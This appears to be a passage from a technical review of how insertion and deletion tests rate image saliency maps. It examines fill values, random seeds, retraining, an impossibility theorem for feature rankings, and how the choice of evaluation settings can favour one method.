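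Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score removes anything that raises or lowers both curves together, but it does not fully correct for the fill value, which also determines which pixel has the larger effect. In the two-pixel model, ranking the second pixel first gives a difference of 0.15 with a black fill and −0.10 with a grey fill. Changing the fill therefore reverses which ranking the combined score favours, as it does for the insertion and deletion scores separately.

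The difference between insertion and deletion scores also has a practical weakness. In the AttEXplore++ comparison on InceptionV3, eleven of the twelve methods have deletion scores between 0.021 and 0.050, while their insertion scores range from 0.143 to 0.534. Because the insertion scores vary more than ten times as much, they almost entirely determine the difference.

Li and colleagues also averaged each score over two fills, black and a blurred copy of the image, to soften the artificial edges that black creates. Averaging makes the score depend less on one arbitrary choice, but the fill that changes the output most also affects the average most. In the two-pixel model, averaging black and grey ranks the second pixel first because black is further than grey from both pixels' values. *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* uses a score that depends on the size of the credits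 as well as their order. The paper reports that this score is 1.6 times less sensitive to the fill, a modest improvement.

### Taking the direction of the change into account

None of these repairs addresses the mismatch in the opening example, where the test measures the effect of turning a pixel black or grey, but the plain gradient describes the effect of a small change. *The Directed Prediction Change* (Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2025) starts from this mismatch. It distinguishes local methods, such as the plain gradient, from methods that explain a difference from a reference input, such as integrated gradients.

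They prove that an ordinary removal test rates a method as optimal if the credits it assigns to any group of pixels always add up to the change in output when the fill replaces that group. The proof also requires the ranking to stay consistent throughout the test. On a linear model, the credits from integrated gradients add up this way when its reference equals the fill. Those from the plain gradient do not, and in their experiments on linear models it scored about as badly as a random map, even though a linear model's weights describe it perfectly.

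Part of the trouble is the sign. With a white fill (1), "removing" the pixels of the two-pixel model raises the score, by 0.1 for the first and 0.8 for the second. The plain gradient predicts exactly that, since both weights are positive and both pixels get brighter, but the ordinary test expects the score to fall and counts the rise against the map. The directed prediction change (DPC) corrects this by multiplying each change in the output by two signs:

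$$\mathrm{DPC}_t = \mathrm{sign}(a_i)\cdot \mathrm{sign}(b_i - x_i)\cdot\big(s_t - s_{t-1}\big).$$

Here aᵢ is the credit of the pixel that the test replaces at step t, bᵢ is its fill value and s is the class score. The product is positive when the score moves in the direction that the map predicts. In the published formula, the middle factor is the sign of the filled pixel itself. The paper fills pixels with zero, so this factor would always be zero, and anyone rebuilding the measure has to follow the explanation in the text instead.

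Iselborn and colleagues tested 4,744 combinations of methods and settings on skin photographs and loan records, with a linear model and a deep network for each. DPC raised the plain gradient's ranking on the linear models, as intended. They also compared DPC with infidelity, an older measure that adds random noise to the input many times and checks how well the map predicts each change in the output. The two measures agreed moderately, with absolute rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.71. DPC needed 40 model evaluations per image, compared with 640 for infidelity, and it gives the same result every time because it uses no random numbers.

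The agreement was less consistent for LIME, a method that fits a simple model around the input and has many settings. On the deep network for the loan data, the two measures ranked these settings in nearly opposite orders. Iselborn and colleagues attribute this to infidelity, which gave most of the settings almost the same score. That may be right, but without a known correct answer, the problem could lie with either measure.

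DPC also worked less well on photographs than on tables. The loan records have 20 features, so the test can replace them one at a time. A photograph has tens of thousands of pixels, so a test with 20 steps has to replace thousands at once. The test adds up their credits and their changes before taking the signs, so pixels that get brighter can cancel those that get darker.

Even with one pixel per step, DPC corrects the direction of a change but not its size. In the two-pixel model, the products for the first and second pixels are 0.9 and 1.2 with a black fill, and 0.4 and 0.2 with a grey fill. All four are positive, so the plain gradient is no longer penalized for the sign, but the second pixel still has the larger product with black and the first has the larger product with grey.

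## Random seeds and settings in the saliency method and in model training

Changing the fill value can change how the methods rank even when every map stays the same. The maps also vary, for three reasons. Many saliency methods use random numbers, so a new seed gives a new map. Most have settings, such as the number of steps, that the user has to choose. Finally, the network comes from a single training run, and a different seed would have given it different parameters.

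Only some of this variation is error. A method's random numbers carry no information about the model, so any effect they have on a map is error. Changing a setting can change what the map measures, but a map that depends heavily on an arbitrary value is hard to defend. Retraining changes the model, so a faithful map should also change if the new model works differently.

### Changing one value at a time

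Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, measured the effect of seeds and settings on 1,735 ImageNet photographs. They used GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, each in an ordinary version and in a version trained to resist attacks, and kept only photographs that all four networks classified correctly. Of the seven saliency methods in the study, the plain gradient and gradient × input have nothing to set. The main tests changed one value at a time in four of the others:

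- **SmoothGrad:** the number of noisy copies, from the default of 50 up to 800.
- **Occlusion:** the width of the patch that slides across the image, from 5 to 53 pixels, and separately by one pixel either way from 53.
- **LIME:** the random seed, which decides which groups of pixels the method hides.
- **Meaningful perturbation:** the random seed, the number of steps and the strength of the blur. This method searches for the smallest area that destroys the model's confidence when blurred.

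For each photograph, they compared a reference map with the maps that other values produced. They measured similarity by the rank correlation between the pixels' credits, by a comparison of the edges in the two maps, and by structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast and equals 1 for identical maps. They also computed insertion and deletion scores for every map.

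The table gives the results for the ordinary ResNet-50. The number after ± is the standard deviation of each photograph's score across the values tried, averaged over all photographs.

| Value changed | Similarity of maps (SSIM) | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, seed | 0.56 | 0.722 ± 0.042 | 0.180 ± 0.028 |
| Meaningful perturbation, seed | 0.72 | 0.618 ± 0.056 | 0.206 ± 0.052 |
| SmoothGrad, number of copies | 0.79 | 0.201 ± 0.039 | 0.234 ± 0.045 |
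| Occlusion, patch width ±1 pixel | 0.96 | 0.596 ± 0.023 | 0.258 ± 0.017 |
| Occlusion, patch width 5 to 53 | 0.82 | 0.485 ± 0.149 | 0.234 ± 0.089 |

Measured by SSIM, a new seed changed LIME's maps more than a large change in patch width changed the occlusion maps. However, the change in patch width affected insertion scores more than three times as much. LIME's apparent stability also depends on the similarity measure. Its maps matched closely when compared by their edges, because LIME divides the photograph into the same groups of pixels whatever the seed, and only the credit assigned to each group changes.

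An arbitrary setting can change the saliency map a user sees. Bansal and colleagues ran occlusion on a picture in which a tennis ball was 84 pixels wide, and patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels all gave blank maps because they covered too little of the ball to affect the classifier. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, large patches gave a highlighted area bigger than the ball. No single patch width suits both pictures, and a user doesn't know in advance how large the relevant object is. Another method, meaningful perturbation, stops after 300 steps by default. Its ResNet-50 map for a photograph of a couch was stable after 209 steps, noisy after 289, 309 and 319, stable again at 379 and 409, and noisy at 449.

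### How an average hides changes in single maps

Results tables usually show one average per method, which can stay the same even when the scores for individual images change. Suppose four photographs get the following insertion scores with two different seeds.

| Photograph | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.55 | +0.15 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
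| D | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The average score doesn't change, although the individual scores change by 0.125 on average. A map can also change without affecting its own score. In the earlier model, whose confidence is 0.9 if pixel 1 or pixel 2 is present and 0.1 otherwise, the rankings 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2, 1, 4, 3 get the same insertion score and the same deletion score, even though no pixel has the same position in both.

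With many photographs, the cancellation is almost complete. If a new seed changes each photograph's score independently, with standard deviation s, then the average over n photographs has a standard deviation of about

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

For LIME on ResNet-50, s = 0.042 and n = 1,735 give 0.001. The average would therefore be stable to about two decimal places, while LIME's maps for the same photograph have an SSIM of only 0.56. Petsiuk and colleagues found a similarly small standard deviation, 0.0006, over three runs of RISE.

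Bansal and colleagues state in their abstract that average scores do not reflect the sensitivity of the maps. This is true for seeds, but another of their experiments shows that it isn't true for settings. Changing the number of pixel groups in LIME moved its average insertion score 130 times as much as changing the seed did. For meaningful perturbation, the blur radius had about 17 times the effect of the seed, and the number of steps had 74 times. Changing a setting tends to move most scores in the same direction, so averaging over more photographs cannot remove its effect as it can when a new seed raises some scores and lowers others. If a new seed moves LIME's average by about 0.001, changing the number of groups moves it by about 0.13, which is more than five times AGI-20's lead of 0.024 over the plain gradient on InceptionV3.

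### AGI's draw of classes

The main random step in AGI is choosing which wrong classes to attack towards. When two seeds each draw 20 of the 999 wrong classes, the two sets share 0.4 classes on average, and about two thirds of the time they share none. Two AGI maps of the same photograph made with different seeds therefore usually explain the prediction "koala" relative to entirely different classes.

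The first step of each attack is enough to see how the draw affects the credits. All the attacks start from the same picture, so a pixel's first credit has the same size whichever class the attack aims at, and only its sign depends on the class. If n₊ of the k attacks give pixel j positive credit, its total after the first step is

$$\varepsilon\,\left|\frac{\partial f^t}{\partial x_j}\right|\,(2n_+ - k).$$

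Suppose the pixel would get positive credit for 60% of all wrong classes. With k = 20, the factor in brackets averages 4 but has a standard deviation of 4.4. It is negative in about 13% of draws and zero in another 12%, so the pixel's credit would be reversed or erased with roughly one seed in four. The seed matters much less for a pixel with positive credit for 95% of the classes, because its factor averages 18 with a standard deviation of about 2. Drawing 80 classes instead of 20 would halve the standard deviation relative to the average but take four times the computation.

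The formula doesn't apply to a whole map, because the attacks follow different paths after the first step. But it does suggest that AGI's strongest credits are fairly repeatable and its weaker ones are not. Pan and colleagues' clipped heatmaps would conceal some of this instability, because they hide the weakest credits. Local Attribution removes this source of randomness by choosing its targets in order of the model's confidence.

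The random draw of classes is unlikely to explain AGI-20's lead over the plain gradient. Even if it changed each photograph's score with a standard deviation of 0.1, more than twice the figure for LIME's seed, the average over 1,000 photographs would move by only about 0.003. This assumes that the program draws new classes for every photograph, because the errors would not cancel if it reused one set. The number of classes is a more serious concern, because it had a much larger effect on AGI's average.

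### AttEXplore's noise and the three-seed test

At each step, AttEXplore averages the gradients of 20 independent noisy copies of the image, which reduces the noise by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. It then takes absolute values, so the remaining noise can't cancel between steps. If a pixel's true average gradient is zero and the noise is normally distributed, each step still credits the pixel, on average, with about 0.18 times the step size times the standard deviation of a single copy's gradient. This false credit appears with every seed, so comparing seeds would not reveal it. Using more copies per step would reduce it.

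*Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration*, which introduced AttEXplore++, compares the insertion and deletion scores of the method's variants across three random seeds, with the settings fixed. The scores barely changed for almost all variants. The paper concludes that the framework is robust to randomness and gives stable and reliable results.

The test shows only that someone who repeats the comparison with a new seed and the same settings should get nearly the same averages. It does not show that the maps are stable, because with 1,000 photographs the averages would hardly move even if many individual maps changed a great deal. The paper warns that randomness can send an attack along different paths for the same input and so make the map unstable, but average scores can't reveal this. Three seeds also give only a rough estimate of the spread. For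 normally distributed scores, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the observed value to about six times that value.

Researchers could easily add a direct test of the maps by saving each photograph's map under every seed, computing the rank correlation between the maps, and reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

The paper also varies several settings, with the seed fixed at 0. For the variant that uses the GRA attack, insertion scores rose on all five networks as the noise amplitude increased from 3.0 to 4.0. This consistency across networks is what one would expect from Bansal and colleagues' results. The main comparison uses 4.0, the highest value tested.

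### Retraining the same network

Integrated gradients with a fixed reference input uses no random numbers, so if its map changes after retraining, the model must have changed. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, used integrated gradients and SHAP to compare networks with the same architecture and training data. Between training runs they changed only the random seed, the order of the training examples or the dropout rate, which is the share of units switched off at random during training.

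Their measure of agreement is unusual. For each pair of trained models, they collected the maps that both produced for the same images and trained a simple classifier to tell which model a map came from. If its accuracy is M, the consistency of the pair is

$$C = 1 - 2\,\lvert M - 0.5\rvert .$$

A classifier that can only guess has M = 0.5, which gives a consistency of 1. One that is always right gives 0.

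| Model and data | Accuracy on the task | Consistency, SHAP | Consistency, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 99.0% | 0.07 | 0 |
| ResNet18, handwritten digits | 99.4% | 0 | not reported |
| DenseNet-121, chest X-rays | 75.7% | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Support vector machine, handwritten digits | 94.1% | 0.94 | not reported |

Retrained networks had almost the same accuracy, but their saliency maps clearly differed. The support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, is a useful control because its training problem has a single best solution, so the seed and the order of the examples should hardly matter. Combining networks into an ensemble made the maps only slightly more consistent. On the X-rays, the consistency of SHAP maps was 0.34 for ensembles of three networks and 0.33 for single networks.

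These figures don't show how different the maps would look to a doctor. Suppose two models give identical maps except that one always assigns slightly more credit to a corner pixel. A classifier could separate the maps perfectly, so the consistency would be 0, though nobody would notice the difference. The measure can also miss large disagreements. If one model highlights the left or right lung at random and the other always highlights the opposite lung on the same X-ray, each model highlights both lungs equally often, and a classifier that sees one map at a time can only guess. The consistency would be 1. Watson and colleagues chose the measure because ordinary similarity measures missed small changes that they considered important. Their overlays of the differences on X-rays are better evidence that some changes matter, since the differences fell on the lungs and heart as well as the background.

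A comparison of the networks' layers supports the view that the models themselves differ. In small networks trained on digits with different seeds, Watson and colleagues found that the final layers were similar but the convolutional layers were not, so the networks computed nearly the same outputs in different ways.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) separated the effect of retraining the model from that of the saliency method's own randomness. The study used a table of breast cancer measurements with 30 features (435 pairs) and called a pair unstable if the two features' order of importance flipped in more than 10% of comparisons.

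| What changed | Unstable pairs |
|---|---|
| The network, over 20 training runs | 380 (87%) |
| SHAP's random sample of 50 background records, with one fixed network | 47 (11%) |
| SHAP's random sample of 200 background records, with one fixed network | 18 (4%) |

Retraining had by far the larger effect. Some of the 87% may come from the data split, because their standard set-up also changes which records are used for training and testing with each seed. In a similar experiment with boosted decision trees, keeping the split fixed reduced the unstable pairs from 162 to 102.

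High stability across training runs does not prove that a saliency method is good. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) reports that guided backpropagation maps for an ImageNet classifier did not change even when random values replaced the network's learned parameters. Such a method would pass any retraining test because its maps are largely independent of what the network has learned. Smoothing can also make maps less specific to the network, though to a lesser degree. Bansal and colleagues found that using more noisy copies of the image in SmoothGrad made the maps for an ordinary ResNet-50 up to 1.4 times as similar to the plain gradient maps of the attack-resistant version, which is a different network.

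### Adversarial training

How a network is trained can also affect how much its maps vary with the saliency method's seed and settings. In adversarial training, the network learns to classify images that have been attacked at each training step. Bansal and colleagues found that on networks trained this way, changing the seed or a setting moved a photograph's scores 2.4 times less on average than on ordinary networks. The maps were also more alike for SmoothGrad and meaningful perturbation, but not consistently for LIME or occlusion, which hide whole regions instead of changing pixels slightly. However, the adversarially trained networks were less accurate, with ResNet-50 falling from 75.6% to 56.3% on ImageNet.

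*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) reports a more mixed result for networks trained on FMNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (ten easy ImageNet classes). Adversarial training made the maps sparser, with most of the credit on fewer pixels, and the maps changed less when random noise was added to the image. However, they did worse on relative output stability, which divides the relative change in a map by the change in the network's class scores. A high value means that the map changes a lot while the output barely changes.

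The table gives the results for the plain gradient. Sparsity runs from 0, when all pixels have equal credit, towards 1. The last column is for networks that also blur their internal features slightly, the remedy Bhusal and colleagues propose.

| Dataset | Sparsity, ordinary | Sparsity, adversarial | Map change per output change, ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
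| FMNIST | 0.54 | 0.74 | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | 0.51 | 0.53 | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

The two stability results can both be true because the second is a ratio, the change in the map divided by the change in the class scores. Adversarial training is designed to keep the output steady, so it shrinks the denominator. Suppose noise changes an ordinary network's map by 10% and its class scores by 0.5, a ratio of 0.2. If adversarial training cuts these changes to 5% and 0.1, the ratio rises to 0.5 even though the map has become steadier. A worse ratio therefore doesn't necessarily mean that users will see maps change more.

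Outside FMNIST, the differences are also small, and the paper gives no spread over repeated training runs. Watson and colleagues' results suggest that two ordinary networks trained from different seeds would also differ, so part of each difference may come from the seed. For integrated gradients on CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the ratio from 4.25 to 4.48. The paper gives the value with blurring as 4.36 in one table and 4.16 in another, a discrepancy nearly as large as the effect of adversarial training. The gain in sparsity on FMNIST and CIFAR-10 is much clearer.

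### An impossibility theorem for correlated features

Retraining can change a saliency map even when it doesn't change the model's outputs. Suppose two pixels always have the same value. The models 0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂ and 0.3x₁ + 0.7x₂ then give identical outputs on every image, so they are equally accurate. At the input (1, 1), integrated gradients with a black reference correctly attributes most of the output to the first pixel in the first model and to the second pixel in the second model.

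Caraker and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem about rankings of features. They define three properties:

- A ranking is **faithful** to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever j has more importance in that model.
- It is **stable** if it is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
- It is **complete** if it orders every pair, with no ties. (This is unrelated to the completeness of integrated gradients.)

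If training can produce one model in which feature j matters more than feature k and another in which k matters more, then no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. A complete ranking has to put one of the two features first, say j. If the ranking is also stable, it puts j first for both models, but a ranking faithful to the second model must put k first. The proof checker Lean has verified the theorem.

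The theorem applies to pixels if two trained networks rank some pair of pixels in opposite orders, which almost certainly happens. Caraker and colleagues also claim that ranking two correlated features amounts to a coin flip. This stronger claim holds only if the features are interchangeable in the data, the training procedure treats them alike, and the set of possible models stays the same when the two features are swapped.

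Pixels in photographs don't meet these conditions exactly. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, but each also has other neighbours, so swapping two of them throughout a dataset would disturb the images. Convolutional networks usually don't meet the condition on the models, because they use the same weights at every position and can't compensate for a swap of just two pixels. Caraker and colleagues say that neural networks satisfy this condition because one can swap their input connections, which is true of fully connected networks.

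The importance scores in the theorem are also global: each feature gets one score, averaged over the whole dataset. A saliency map explains one image, and a pixel position that shows fur in one photograph may show sky in the next. The short proof still works if one fixes a single image and compares its maps across models. Caraker and colleagues also argue that rankings for single inputs are, on average, at least as unstable as global ones, but this is not true in general, because averaging over images can shrink the gap between two features as well as the noise. Suppose that pixel 1 has credit 1 and pixel 2 has credit 0 on one image, that the values are reversed on another, and that retraining changes each credit slightly. The ranking on each image never flips, but the two global averages are nearly equal, so their order can flip about half the time.

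The ranking of two correlated features is unstable only when they also have similar importance. In the breast cancer data, two tumour measurements with a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance swapped places in 48% of comparisons between boosted-tree models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped in only 2%. In artificial data with groups of features correlated at 0.9, the order within a group differed in 48% of model pairs, but the order between groups differed in fewer than 2%.

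For images, this suggests that the exact order of neighbouring pixels on a dog's ear depends mostly on the training run, while the ranking of the ear above the sky may well stay the same when the network is retrained. The insertion and deletion scores depend on the full order, but swapping two similar neighbours hardly changes them. The theorem does not limit how well a map can explain one fixed network, because a conflict arises only when the same ranking must also hold for other networks. It applies equally to every saliency method, so it gives no reason to prefer one over another.

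Caraker and colleagues propose training at least 25 models and averaging their importance scores, accepting ties between interchangeable features. For the pair of breast cancer features with a correlation of 0.98, the flip rate fell from 45% with single models to 30% with averages of 25, and to zero with averages of 50. Since they had trained only 50 models, the rate probably fell to zero because every average of 50 used the same models. For an image classifier, this remedy would mean training dozens of networks, and the averaged map would describe what the training procedure tends to produce. A hospital that wants to know why its network flagged a particular scan would still need the map for that network.

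## How evaluation settings can be chosen to favour a method

Insertion and deletion tests have their own settings, separate from those of the saliency methods they score. Most saliency maps have no known correct answer to compare against, so nobody can prove which of several reasonable settings is right. Whoever runs the test has to choose, and that person has often invented one of the methods being compared.

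### The settings of a removal test

*From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) lists four settings: the number of pixels per step, the fill value, how the curve is reduced to one number, and the normalisation of the map. The order of removal, the stopping point and the treatment of ties also matter.

| Setting | What it controls | Some choices in use |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels per step | How closely the test follows the ranking, and how often it runs the model | One row of pixels; 10% of the image |
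| Fill value | What the model receives in place of a removed pixel | Black, average colour, noise, blur |
| Order and stopping point | Which pixels go first, and how many go in total | Most or least relevant first; the whole image, 90% of it, or until the decision changes |
| Summary of the curve | Which feature of the curve counts | Area; correlation between credits and outputs |
| Normalisation | The range of the credits before scoring | None; subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation |
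| Ties | The order of pixels with equal credit | Whatever the software does |

Papers combine these settings freely. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) removes the least relevant pixels first, in 128 levels up to 90% of the image, and treats a high area under the curve as good. It calls the result a deletion score, although Petsiuk and colleagues remove the most relevant pixels first and treat a low area as good.

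The number of pixels removed per step can by itself decide which saliency map wins. The earlier four-pixel model has confidence 0.1 + 0.5p₁ + 0.2p₂ + 0.1p₃ and a black fill. One map ranks the pixels 1, 4, 2, 3, and another ranks them 3, 1, 2, 4. Removing one pixel at a time gives deletion scores of 0.375 and 0.425, so the first map wins, since lower is better. Removing two at a time gives 0.45 and 0.40, so the second wins, because the order within a step no longer counts. Very small steps require many runs of the model and can act as adversarial attacks, so they are not a safe default.

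The choice of fill value can change how methods rank, for reasons Picard and colleagues worked out. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, found that the same two methods always had the best deletion scores, but which one came first depended on the fill value.

Normalisation often has no effect, because subtracting a constant from every pixel's credit and dividing by a positive number leaves the order of the pixels unchanged. Taking absolute values as well can change the order, by moving a strongly negative pixel from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

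Ties between pixels' credits are easy to overlook. In an experiment in *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026), between 6% and 50% of pixels had a credit of exactly zero. After the test had removed all the other pixels, the software's tie-breaking method determined the order in which these were removed. Two maps that differed only by a positive scale factor could therefore produce different removal orders.

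### Searching for a favourable test

Wickstrøm and colleagues treat the choice of settings as an adversarial attack on the evaluation. The attacker makes a small, innocent-looking change to the test instead of the image. Let F be a score for which higher is better (for deletion, minus the area), e_m the map from method m, and A* the set of allowed settings. The attacker can improve one method's score,

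$$\max_{a\in A^*} F(e_m, a),$$

or improve it relative to its rivals:

$$\max_{a\in A^*}\Big[F(e_m,a)-\sum_{m'\neq m}F(e_{m'},a)\Big].$$

The allowed settings were ones that other researchers already use, so a reader would have no reason to object to them. There were three step sizes (half a row of pixels, one row or two rows), three ways to fill the removed pixels (uniform noise, normally distributed noise or a blurred copy of the image), and normalisation on or off, which makes 18 combinations. The starting point was one row per step, uniform noise and no normalisation. Every test removed the whole image, starting with the most relevant pixels, and measured the area under the resulting curve, so lower is better.

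The experiments compared the plain gradient, LRP and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that hides random groups of pixels. The test images were 1,000 handwritten digits (MNIST), 1,000 pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST), 500 small chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST) and 100 ImageNet photographs. LeNet, a small convolutional network, classified the first three sets, and ResNet18 classified the photographs.

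On MNIST, replacing uniform noise with blurring changed the winner. The plain gradient scored 20.23 and LRP 25.19 with noise, while LRP scored 19.31 and the plain gradient 22.96 with blurring. This is probably because the digits have a black background. Noise brightens background pixels, which can disrupt the network's predictions, but blurring leaves black areas black. A method that ranks some background pixels highly therefore does better when the evaluation uses noise and worse when it uses blurring.

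The next table gives the results of the search for settings that favour one method over the other two.

| Images | Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Plain gradient | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None (starting point) | 25.19 | 20.23 | 23.94 |
| MNIST | LRP | 37.79 | 46.23 | 50.77 |
| MNIST | Plain gradient | 51.41 | 41.57 | 49.25 |
| MNIST | KernelSHAP | 12.07 | 9.72 | 11.53 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | None (starting point) | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
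| PneumoniaMNIST | LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | Plain gradient | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |
| ImageNet | None (starting point) | 129.61 | 124.93 | 128.72 |
| ImageNet | LRP | 128.02 | 123.93 | 131.97 |
| ImageNet | Plain gradient | 167.14 | 147.56 | 167.74 |
| ImageNet | KernelSHAP | 74.93 | 74.21 | 74.66 |

On PneumoniaMNIST, each of the three methods ranks first under the settings chosen to favour it. On ImageNet and FashionMNIST, the plain gradient ranks first under all the settings tested.

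### Areas counted in steps

Some of these changes are only changes of unit. The settings that favour the plain gradient on MNIST roughly double all three scores, because the area under the curve is not divided by the number of steps. A digit has 28 rows, so removing one row's worth of pixels at a time gives 28 readings with 27 gaps between them, and removing half a row's worth gives 56 readings with 55 gaps. Dividing each score by the number of gaps gives the average height of the curve. Readers can infer the number of steps from the size of the undivided scores.

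| MNIST settings chosen to favour | Steps | LRP | Plain gradient | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 28 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| LRP | 56 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Plain gradient | 56 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| KernelSHAP | 14 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

Only the settings chosen for LRP made a substantial difference. The settings chosen for KernelSHAP halved the number of steps, which cut its deficit against the plain gradient from 3.71 to 1.81 but left the average heights of the curves unchanged.

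The same effect accounts for some, but not all, of the improvement the search makes to a single method's score. On PneumoniaMNIST, the search reduced the plain gradient's score from 23.28 to 4.23. If the lower score comes from 14 steps, the average height still fell a lot, from 0.86 to 0.33.

The PneumoniaMNIST result also needs some qualification. LRP's win there repeats the starting result with twice as many steps. The other two settings move LRP from first place to last. The plain gradient wins under one and KernelSHAP under the other, but only by about 2%, and each method's score is nearly the same under both. If these two settings differ only in normalisation, which seems likely, random noise may have decided the order. The tables include no measure of spread that would settle this.

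These experiments show how much room there is for manipulation, but not that anyone has exploited it. Such manipulation would be hard to detect afterwards. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) studied a related problem in counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to change to get a different decision. Cherry-picking often changed the explanations' quality scores less than a new random seed did, and it could improve them. The paper therefore recommends limiting undisclosed choices over trying to detect cherry-picking from the scores.

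### Average rank over all settings

The remedy that Wickstrøm and colleagues propose is to run every allowed setting and average the ranks, which they call the mean resilience rank. With M methods, the lowest area in each setting gets rank 0 and the highest M − 1. If R_m(a) is the rank of method m under setting a, its average is

$$r_m = \frac{1}{|A^*|}\sum_{a\in A^*}\frac{R_m(a)}{M}.$$

The two MNIST tests with noise and blurring are enough to show the calculation.

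| Method | Rank with noise | Rank with blurring | Average rank | Average divided by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| LRP | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| KernelSHAP | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.50 |

The plain gradient wins because it does fairly well in both tests. A researcher can no longer change the result by picking one of the two fills, but can still affect it by choosing which settings to include. Suppose the allowed set had one kind of noise and three strengths of blur, and the methods ranked in the same order at all three strengths. LRP would then average 0.17 and the plain gradient 0.25, so LRP would win. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen set can make manipulation easier.

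Ranks also don't show how far apart two methods are. On ImageNet, a lead of 0.45 under one setting counts as much as a lead of nearly 20 under another. Adding or removing a method changes the scale of the ranks, so average ranks from different studies are not comparable. Running all 18 settings takes 21 times as many model evaluations as the starting test.

An average can hide a setting that matters only in rare combinations. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) gives an artificial example from data analysis in general, where some decisions are harmless on average but cause serious problems in a few configurations. Publishing the score for every setting alongside the average would let readers find such cases.

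### The plain gradient's rank on ImageNet

The published average ranks for ImageNet are 0.26 for LRP, 0.33 for KernelSHAP and 0.41 for the plain gradient. This puts the plain gradient last, although it has the lowest area in all four ImageNet comparisons above. Both could be true, because those comparisons cover only 4 of the 18 settings, but the plain gradient would then have to come last in at least 8 of the other 14 to average 0.41.

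The searches make this very unlikely. Whenever the plain gradient is last, LRP or KernelSHAP must be first, and a search for settings that favour that method should have found the setting. The published choices fit a rule that sums the favoured method's leads over its two rivals, which differs slightly from the printed formula. In its best ImageNet setting, LRP trails the plain gradient by 4.09 and leads KernelSHAP by 3.95, a total of −0.14. Any setting that put LRP first would have a positive total. The best total for KernelSHAP is −0.18. If the searches covered all 18 settings, the plain gradient was first in every one, and its average rank should be 0.

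The most likely explanation is a sorting mistake. The methods can be numbered 0 for LRP, 1 for the plain gradient and 2 for KernelSHAP. A common programming function sorts the scores and returns the methods' numbers from best to worst, which for the starting MNIST scores is 1, 2, 0. Reading this list as the ranks of LRP, the plain gradient and KernelSHAP, in that order, gives the plain gradient rank 2, the worst, although it scored best.

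The published figures closely match what this mistake would produce. On FashionMNIST, where the plain gradient ranks first in every comparison, the mistake would always give LRP the number 1, for an average of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0. Those are the published values, even though LRP actually ranks second in some comparisons and third in others. The MNIST averages and standard deviations also match. The ImageNet averages match if the figures for LRP and KernelSHAP were also swapped.

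With correct ranks, the plain gradient would have an average rank of 0 on ImageNet and FashionMNIST and about 0.11 on MNIST, the best of the three methods on each dataset. Wickstrøm and colleagues instead conclude that LRP and KernelSHAP rank consistently higher. The error does not affect the argument for averaging over settings, but it makes the published ranks unreliable for choosing a method.

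### Searching for the best-scoring map

A researcher can also keep the test fixed and search for a map that does well on it. Barkan, Elisha and colleagues (2024) do this openly in *BEE*. BEE, short for baseline exploration-exploitation, resembles integrated gradients but works on the output of the network's last convolutional or attention layer. For each image, it draws eight reference inputs, computes a map from each, scores all eight maps on the chosen metric and keeps the best.

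The references come from five types: constant values, blurred copies, uniform noise, noise centred on the input, and training images. In a preliminary phase with 5,000 images, the program learns which type tends to perform best for which kind of image. An optional version keeps adjusting what it learned on the image it is explaining.

BEE runs its search separately for each of eight metrics, so one photograph can get eight different maps. Noise centred on the input produced the best map for insertion in 41% of cases, while uniform noise did so for deletion in 51%. BEE's insertion and deletion scores for the same photograph can therefore come from different maps.

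The table gives scores in percent for ResNet101 on ImageNet.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients on pixels | 39.87 | 13.49 |
| Integrated gradients on pixels, with BEE's search | 42.13 | 13.01 |
| Integrated gradients on the last layer | 47.53 | 13.72 |
| Grad-CAM | 48.14 | 13.97 |
| BEE | 51.15 | 11.19 |
| BEE, adjusted on each image | 51.73 | 10.42 |

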